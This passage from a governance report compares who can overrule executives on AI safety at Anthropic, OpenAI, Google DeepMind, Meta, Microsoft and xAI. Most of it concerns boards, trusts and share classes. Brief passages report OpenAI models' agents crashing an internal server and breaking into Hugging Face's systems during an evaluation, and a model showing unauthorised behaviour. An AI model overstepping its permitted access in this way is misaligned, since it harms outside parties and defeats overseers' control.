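A day earlier, the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a particular model and the other the direction of the company's research. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

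The passage that Zinner quotes does not name who made the determination. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides questions of interpretation and makes the final decision on risk assessments with the chief executive, so those two are the most likely to have made it. That is an inference from the rules, and Anthropic could have involved the board. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page as of November 12. Investors therefore learned of a major safety finding from a document in which securities law punishes misleading statements. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic handles its obligations under California's Senate Bill 53 in separate documents, much as OpenAI does.

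The finding does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy's plan for this threshold consists of five kinds of work:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-equipped attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic tests of Claude's alignment, including attempts to fool the testing methods;
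- an internal team that finds ways around the safeguards more effectively than all the participants in the company's public reward programmes combined;
- Risk Reports on all this work, which at least one disinterested outside expert reviews.

Some of the work began long before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6 the company met its goal for internal attacks on its safeguards for one set of them, the classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

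Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at the same threshold go much further. Under them, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even an employee with maximum access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not promise to adopt these controls alone, including those on its own CEO, Dario Amodei.

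It is also unclear how far the finding triggers the policy's other rules. A significantly redacted Risk Report must go through full external review if it covers a "highly capable" model, and a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. The November finding was about the overall pace of progress and future models. It may not apply to any existing model, in which case this requirement would not take effect until Anthropic identified a model that does cross the threshold. The plan for outside review at the threshold has no such condition, so on a fair reading the next report should get some review either way. The conditional promises to delay also cover models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which seems to fit the November finding better.

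On November 30, three weeks after the finding, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was narrower than the pause in development that the 2023 policy had promised. It was also voluntary, as Anthropic had stated explicitly since April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The November pause depended on Anthropic's willingness, and the company could also end it by choice, because the policy sets no test that it must pass before it resumes releases.

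### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework. The company sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels" and tests models for early signs that they are approaching one. When the tests raise an alert, staff draw up a response plan. Under the February 2025 version, the plan went for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both at Google DeepMind, "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that had reached a critical level could go on general release only after the appropriate body had found the safety case adequate.

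In an April 2025 post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Google DeepMind named some of the people involved. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which recommends safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles.

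Councils make it harder for one executive to push a release through. But Google can choose which council handles a case, because the framework uses "such as" and "and/or" when it lists them. An outsider also cannot tell from the framework how the members vote or who breaks a tie. The 2025 text left open whether Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, or Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, could overrule the councils.

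In September 2026 Google introduced "tracked" warning levels below the critical ones for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, and raised the security it expects for three types of dangerous capability, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Earlier warnings give the councils more time, provided the evidence reaches them.

Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported in August that 90 specialists who prepare that evidence would move in September from DeepMind to Google's public policy and government relations unit. They assess Gemini, Google's main family of models, for risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The transfer could make them more independent, since they would no longer answer to the laboratory whose models they test. But a policy unit has its own interest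 in how the results look to regulators, and its staff work further from the engineers who know what a model can do.

Gemini 4 Argon was the first big test after the move. On September 30 Google withheld the model from the public for the time being and gave access only to a restricted group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), published two weeks later, is the company's account of the safety work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against critical and tracked levels, and has sections on independent outside testing and a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind. Google was willing to limit a flagship release on safety grounds, though AFP attributed the decision to the company as a whole.

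### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 describes the clearest procedure of the three. Staff first test a model for early signs of dangerous ability in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy, and examine it more deeply if they find any. They then write a recommendation arguing that the protections have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The recommendation goes to the "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme, "or their delegates", who make the final decision. The framework does not name them.

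The same officers must check that staff made a good-faith attempt to find the limits of the model's abilities. This duty is useful because half-hearted testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The framework places the process under internal audit and board oversight, but does not require the officers to notify the board of each decision.

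Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A "leadership team" then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires stronger protections. Meta did not say who is on the team or whether it includes Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The framework limits the team's choices. Meta should not release a model at its "high" risk level, and should stop developing one at its "critical" level if it cannot reduce the danger. These details describe the earlier text, which Meta updated in April 2026 and renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

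xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It planned to assign a "risk owner" to each area, such as weapons or loss of control, but it did not name these people or give anyone the final say on a release. Instead it relied partly on numerical tests. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects, for example, and lie less than half the time on a particular test of honesty.

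A fixed passing score has an advantage over an executive's judgement, since an executive may relax the standard to meet a launch date. But people choose the score and can change it. A model that lied 45 per cent of the time on the honesty test would have passed. The score also could not determine what to do about a danger that the tests did not cover.

### Who controls the votes at the parent companies?

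Shareholders do not normally vote on model releases, but they elect the directors, so voting control determines whether anyone can remove the people who approve them.

At Meta nobody can do so against Zuckerberg's wishes. He runs the company, chairs its board and holds about 60 per cent of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement. Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI. He runs SpaceX and controls its shareholder votes, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

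Alphabet's two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of its votes in 2025. Both are directors, and acting together they could replace the board, and through it the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and each share carries one vote. Its directors therefore have more freedom to dismiss a chief executive, though the large investment funds that hold shares in it may be more likely to act over falling profits than over an unsafe model.

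Anthropic divides the power between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the general votes from the stock market listing onwards. The Trust, however, elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

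### The five companies compared

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe their 2025 texts, except where a later date appears.

| Company | Who prepares the evidence | Who recommends | Who signs | Who must be told | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal specialists | No designated body; staff give feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, which must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models |
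| Google DeepMind | Risk specialists, in Google's policy unit since September 2026 | AGI Safety Council, on safety measures | One or more councils | Governments, as an aim, if a serious public danger remains | Safety case before large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| Meta | Research and product teams | The same teams, with other reviewers | Unnamed leadership team | Nobody specified | Fewer staff have access as risk rises |
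| Microsoft | Testing staff, sometimes with outside experts | Staff, in writing | Unnamed executive officers or delegates | No notice for each decision; general board oversight | Tests during development; sign-off before deployment |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody named | Possibly law enforcement, in an emergency | Criteria mainly concern release |

The companies differ most over internal deployment. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, so the check comes before that use begins. Under its 2025 text, Meta's approach was to give fewer people access, down to a small number of experts at the critical level. Anthropic's policy has the most detailed reporting rules, but they mostly govern what it must publish afterwards, and the 30-day period starts only when the company itself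 determines that a model is significantly riskier.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets minimum requirements for the framework of any of these companies that counts as a large developer. The framework must describe how the company reviews its protections before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. It must also describe the company's internal governance, but it does not have to name the person who signs off.

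## Who can overrule OpenAI's executives?

The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can both overrule Sam Altman on safety. The board appoints the directors of the company he runs and can replace them. The SSC can halt the release of a model, and its chair has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

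### The Foundation and the company it controls

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

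When OpenAI restructured on October 28, 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft then held about 27 per cent of the company, the Foundation held 26 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26 per cent stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it alone can appoint the company's directors as long as it holds those shares. It can also remove directors, though other shareholders may have this power too, because the agreement does not describe it as "sole". The Foundation itself has no shareholders, and its directors fill vacancies on their own board.

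Most directors sit on both boards. The table combines OpenAI's list with the appointments the OpenAI Foundation announced in July and September 2026. The last full list of SSC members appears to be from September 2024.

| Director | Foundation board | Company board | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair | — |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | — |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Member in 2024 |
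| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | Yes | — |
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Observer without a vote | Chair |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | Member in 2024 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Yes | — |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | Member in 2024 |
| David Vélez (from July 2026) | Yes | Yes | — |
| Robin Vince (from July 2026) | Yes | Yes | — |
| Paul Christiano (from September 2026) | Yes | Observer without a vote | Member |

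Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on their own dismissal if the Foundation wanted to remove that board for ignoring a danger. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Two separate boards could give the company conflicting instructions, and a Foundation board of outsiders would know less about the business.

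A clause in the company's charter should reduce the conflict of interest. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation would normally weigh. A director therefore has the same duty on both boards when a matter counts as safety or security. If executives wanted to cut a model's testing from six weeks to two in order to launch before a rival, the directors could consider revenue only if the cut counted as a scheduling decision rather than a safety decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, pointed out in September that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides which matters count as safety or security.

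### What the Safety and Security Committee can see and do

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety and security processes. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) reports that the company adopted recommendations in five areas: independent governance, tighter security, more openness, more work with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for model launches. Under the first, the SSC became an independent board committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

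The review also said that the SSC would approve the new framework for launches. Seven months later, the second version of the Preparedness Framework let the company's leadership decide on changes to the framework. The SSC may have approved that version privately, but the text does not preserve its right to approve the framework.

The company's leaders brief the SSC on the safety tests for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on current and future models, and on how models behave after release, and it meets the safety and security teams. Since the restructuring, Kolter has been entitled to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information that goes to them. Despite these broad rights, much of what he sees still comes from the managers whose decisions he reviews.

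Kolter told the Associated Press that the SSC's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential threats (Fortune, 2025). It therefore includes chatbots that damage people's mental health as well as models that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

### Does the SSC have the final say on releases?

Published accounts seem to disagree about who has the final say. Drawing on the technology site TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the SSC makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. The Preparedness Framework gives all final decisions to the chief executive or a delegate and allows the board to reverse them. OpenAI writes there only that the SSC "provides oversight".

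The two accounts describe different stages. Altman or his delegate decides for management, and the SSC can then block that decision. Under the California agreement, the SSC can require protective measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the framework's thresholds would permit the release. The press is therefore right that the SSC can have the final say when it wants to stop a model, but it cannot order a release that Altman opposes.

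The framework is also six months older than the agreement, and OpenAI can rewrite it. The agreement binds OpenAI, so it should prevail if the two conflict.

California required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It is unclear whether this means that every major release needs the SSC's consent or that a release goes ahead unless the SSC objects. If a crucial test result reached the SSC late, only the first rule would delay the release. Kolter has referred in testimony to a "final review" of models, which suggests that the SSC does examine them before release. The contract would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

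It is also uncertain whether the SSC could stop a training run. Its oversight covers both the development and deployment of models, and the approval right seems broad enough to include training. But the strongest measure named in the agreement is halting a release. Public accounts attribute the 2026 pauses to the company and do not mention an order from the SSC.

### The Mission Advisory Council

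Three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed an open letter in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. They chose these recipients on the grounds that they "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

That phrase is the only public evidence of what the council does. OpenAI does not appear to have published the council's members, rules or decisions. The California agreement, Delaware's list of conditions and OpenAI's description of its structure do not mention it. The letter is written as if everyone on the email thread knows how unusual the Hugging Face investigation was, so the council may include people with inside knowledge of the company.

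The council is best treated as an advisory body, as its name suggests, because no known document gives it the authority to overrule anyone. Its name resembles that of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee, whose members must be available to meet California's Attorney General twice a year, but no public information connects the two.

### What can the attorneys general enforce?

State attorneys general supervise charities, so two of them could bargain with OpenAI over its corporate structure. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the Attorney General legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the restructuring plan for a year with help from independent lawyers and a financial adviser, then decided not to object, subject to a list of commitments. California's Attorney General,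 Rob Bonta, put much the same list into a signed agreement.

The California agreement has the clearest means of enforcement. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Its main protections against a quiet loss of control are these:

- The Foundation must warn the Attorney General before any material change to the SSC's authority.
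- It must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that would remove its sole right to appoint directors.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets or, with an exception for some acquisitions, to create new shares that vote on directors.
- The Attorney General can hire experts to review the transactions that require notice, at the Foundation's expense.

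The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter.

Notice gives the Attorney General time to act on a proposed change but no power to veto it. An attorney general who objected would have to negotiate or go to court within three weeks. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control. That would probably count as a change of control and require notice, but most of the board members making the decision are also directors of the company.

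The agreement protects the SSC's powers better than its membership. The chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, but the agreement sets no rules for choosing the other members. It does not require OpenAI to tell the Attorney General each time the SSC objects to a model, so an attorney general might never learn that executives had ignored an objection. Employees and members of the public can complain to the Attorney General, but they probably cannot sue under the agreement because they are not parties to it.

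OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation named Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also advises the US government. His appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors including Kolter. California's wording differs slightly, requiring that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to the date of the agreement, one of the directors from October 2025 should have left the company's board, and Christiano would not count because he joined later. California's Attorney General could reasonably accept him anyway, since his appointment adds the separation between the boards that the clause was meant to create.

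### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board used its greatest power on November 17, 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned in protest. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered both men jobs. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them unless the board resigned.

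Altman returned as chief executive under a deal announced on November 21. Three of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed and later joined the SSC. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the affair. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it, and that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to these events.

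The board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not sustain the decision once employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them, because OpenAI would be worth very little without its staff. Future boards will take this into account when they consider dismissing a popular chief executive.

The episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if the SSC halted a release. The dispute was about trust in Altman, and employees lose far less when one model is delayed than when they lose a leader. Some employees might support the SSC. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development.

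### Has the SSC stopped a model since?

The best evidence comes from Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Not For Private Gain* quotes him from the transcript as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the SSC had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted.

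The delays probably happened, because the person best placed to know testified to them under oath. But the testimony also helped OpenAI's defence in a case about whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why, or whether this happened before or after the restructuring. Because the company complied each time, the delays do not show what would happen if Altman refused.

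The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 cannot safely be credited to the SSC. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the SSC. Saachi Jain added in a statement that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

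The committee's clearest power is over releases, and the Hugging Face incident exposed a limit of that power. Not For Private Gain describes several decisions that staff made while the models were still in testing. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models' agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and the agents later broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

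It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The SSC could have intervened in June only if the warnings had reached it and it had the authority to stop an evaluation. OpenAI later said the SSC would oversee the investigation, which is useful but comes after the damage. Sizov reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September 11.

### Is the Foundation independent enough, and does it have the staff?

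In a news report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that the SSC had asked for delays and the company had accepted them, which answers part of this criticism. Weissman's broader point about the full board is harder to dismiss, because Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and their members as largely deferring to Altman.

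The two directors who joined in July do little to separate the boards. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs BNY, a large financial services company. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI features both firms as customers on its website. A customer can still be a demanding director, since a bank has good reason to want safe software. But the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent, and OpenAI has not published the standard it uses.

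The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's success. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will receive many more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, because growth pays for the Foundation's charitable work. But a long delay to an important model could reduce the value of the Foundation's endowment. The charter's rule against considering shareholders' returns is meant to stop directors from weighing that loss, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

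The more immediate problem is a lack of resources. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but it had no chief executive. At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This suggests that the Foundation expects to rely on the company's experts rather than employ its own, although Taylor was answering a question about safety research and had not necessarily forgotten the SSC.

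OpenAI has not answered these points one by one. It accused an earlier group of critics of "serious misconceptions" in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), but that was before the final structure existed. When CalMatters asked about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, OpenAI did not reply (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

The most substantial response so far is Christiano's appointment, which the OpenAI Foundation justified by the need for people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He has technical expertise but no vote on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was encouraged by how seriously the other members of the Safety and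 Security Committee took the problem, but did not want his arrival to count as an endorsement of OpenAI's practices.

The California agreement gives the Foundation a way to address the lack of staff that its critics complain about. The company must provide, free of charge, the employees, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. The SSC could therefore seek its own team to examine test results and report directly to Kolter, but it would need the support of the board, which includes Altman and eight other company directors.

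## Who can overrule Anthropic's executives?

Anthropic's board can overrule Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of that board. The trustees' influence depends mainly on whom they choose as directors, because they do not run the company and they approve its models only in one narrow case under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its seven co-founders have held a majority of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide.

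### A trust with no owners to enrich

The LTBT exists to keep Anthropic to its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for particular people, such as someone's children. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust's trustees as independent of the company's management and investors. Their power comes from a single Class T share, which pays no dividends but lets them elect and remove certain directors.

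Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created Class T stock in 2023, when it closed a funding round. The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so unlike members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, they do not need the chief executive's approval for another term. The company still has some say in who joins. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic wrote that trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", but it did not explain how much weight its views carry.

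The Trust's power grew in steps. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's designers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan. The Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, depending on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, gives September 2027 as the deadline for a Trust-elected majority.

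On April 14, 2026, ahead of schedule, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. Kingston's answer to whether the company had kept its promise is "Kinda", and later events support him. Jay Kreps, another director appointed by the Trust, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

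That left three directors from the Trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three others. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, while preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. For more than four months, the Trust was entitled to a majority, but its directors held only half the seats. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive unless he had a conflict of interest.

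The Trust has had gaps of its own. Four trustees were in office in late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

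Anthropic must warn the Trust before it takes certain major steps. The examples loops found in the charter are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can then ask their directors to stop the step, if the warning comes early enough for the board to act.

Accounts differ on how far this power goes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

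### Votes and seats since the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and expected them to begin trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes five classes of stock, three of which give their holders power but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial value |
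|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
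| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares keep its largest business partners out of shareholder votes. They are unrelated to the Class N shares through which the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. Anthropic's partners can still apply pressure in other ways. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose money from Google, which has no vote, if a profitable model were delayed for a long time.

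In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve a new share class, Class F. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Their single Class F share would keep 50.1 per cent of the general vote however much stock Anthropic issued.

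The founders' financial stake is much smaller. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figure of 846.8 million shares for a 5 per cent stake. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would not reduce their power under Class F. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

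The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, their 50.1 per cent is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide a shareholder vote, but if three are in favour, three are against and one abstains, the Class A shareholders decide it.

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes normally determine the other three. Public shareholders can vote on those three but cannot outvote the founders if the founders agree. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the KSL news site, adds that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board. This exempts Anthropic from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

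The board also has a safety and risk committee. In late October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills. The committee is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but it is not known to have a comparable right to halt a release. If it disagreed with the executives, its surest option would be to persuade the full board, which can overrule them.

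Employees hold Class E stock, which gives them a vote on specified protections, and a dispute over the Trust's choice of a director can go to them. The founders do not hold Class E stock, so they would have to persuade employees in order to overrule the Trust in the way Mowshowitz described. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a competitor lose this stock, so those who resign over safety and join a rival lose their vote.

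Class F ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. Public shareholders would then control the general vote, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. They would gain influence slowly, because the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms and only about a third of its seats would come up for election each year. The Trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once Class F ends.

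### Replacing a director after a safety failure

Suppose an Anthropic model helps criminals shut down several hospitals. The trustees learn that a director they elected had read a warning about the model two months earlier and kept it from the rest of the board, and they want to remove that director.

The trustees first have to agree among themselves, which is harder with an empty seat because four trustees can split evenly. If they agree, they can use the Class T share to remove the director and elect someone else. The founders' 50.1 per cent does not count in this election, and public shareholders have no part in it.

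If the founders object to the replacement, the dispute can go to a formal vote of the employees. Some of them will know far more than any outside investor about how the warning got lost. Many will also own Anthropic stock, which could fall on news of a fight over the board. At OpenAI in 2023, employees reversed a board decision by threatening to resign. A formal vote at Anthropic might settle the dispute with less damage to the company.

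If the employees back the Trust, the new director takes office, but the model is still on the market. To withdraw it over Amodei's objection, the Trust's four directors would have to vote together or win over one of the others. The same majority could dismiss him as chief executive but not remove him from the board, because the Trust can remove only its own directors. He could still vote against his successor's proposals.

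All this could take a long time. The trustees left Kreps's seat empty for months even though there was no emergency and no known objection to the appointment. In a crisis, they would do better to first call their existing directors, who could order a pause the same day. The power to appoint directors is more useful for making sure that the next board takes warnings seriously.

### What the Trust is known to have influenced

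The board's membership is the clearest evidence of the Trust's influence. In October, three directors held the Trust's seats: Hastings, the lead independent director, and the two members of the safety and risk committee. However, Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention that the Trust had chosen him, and loops inferred this by eliminating the other possibilities.

The Trust's influence on particular models is much harder to establish, because trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks, without a public vote. Press accounts have suggested that the Trust had a part in the limited rollout of Mythos, the model that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations. If so, it probably acted through advice or through its directors, because it has no general right to approve releases.

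No Anthropic trustee is known to have given testimony like Zico Kolter's about delays at OpenAI. The trustees have not had a similar occasion to describe their work, so this does not show that they have been passive. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, closes with a commentary from the Trust. If the trustees used that commentary to name a decision they had opposed, outsiders could begin to judge how much the company listens to them.

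### What would it take to dissolve the Trust?

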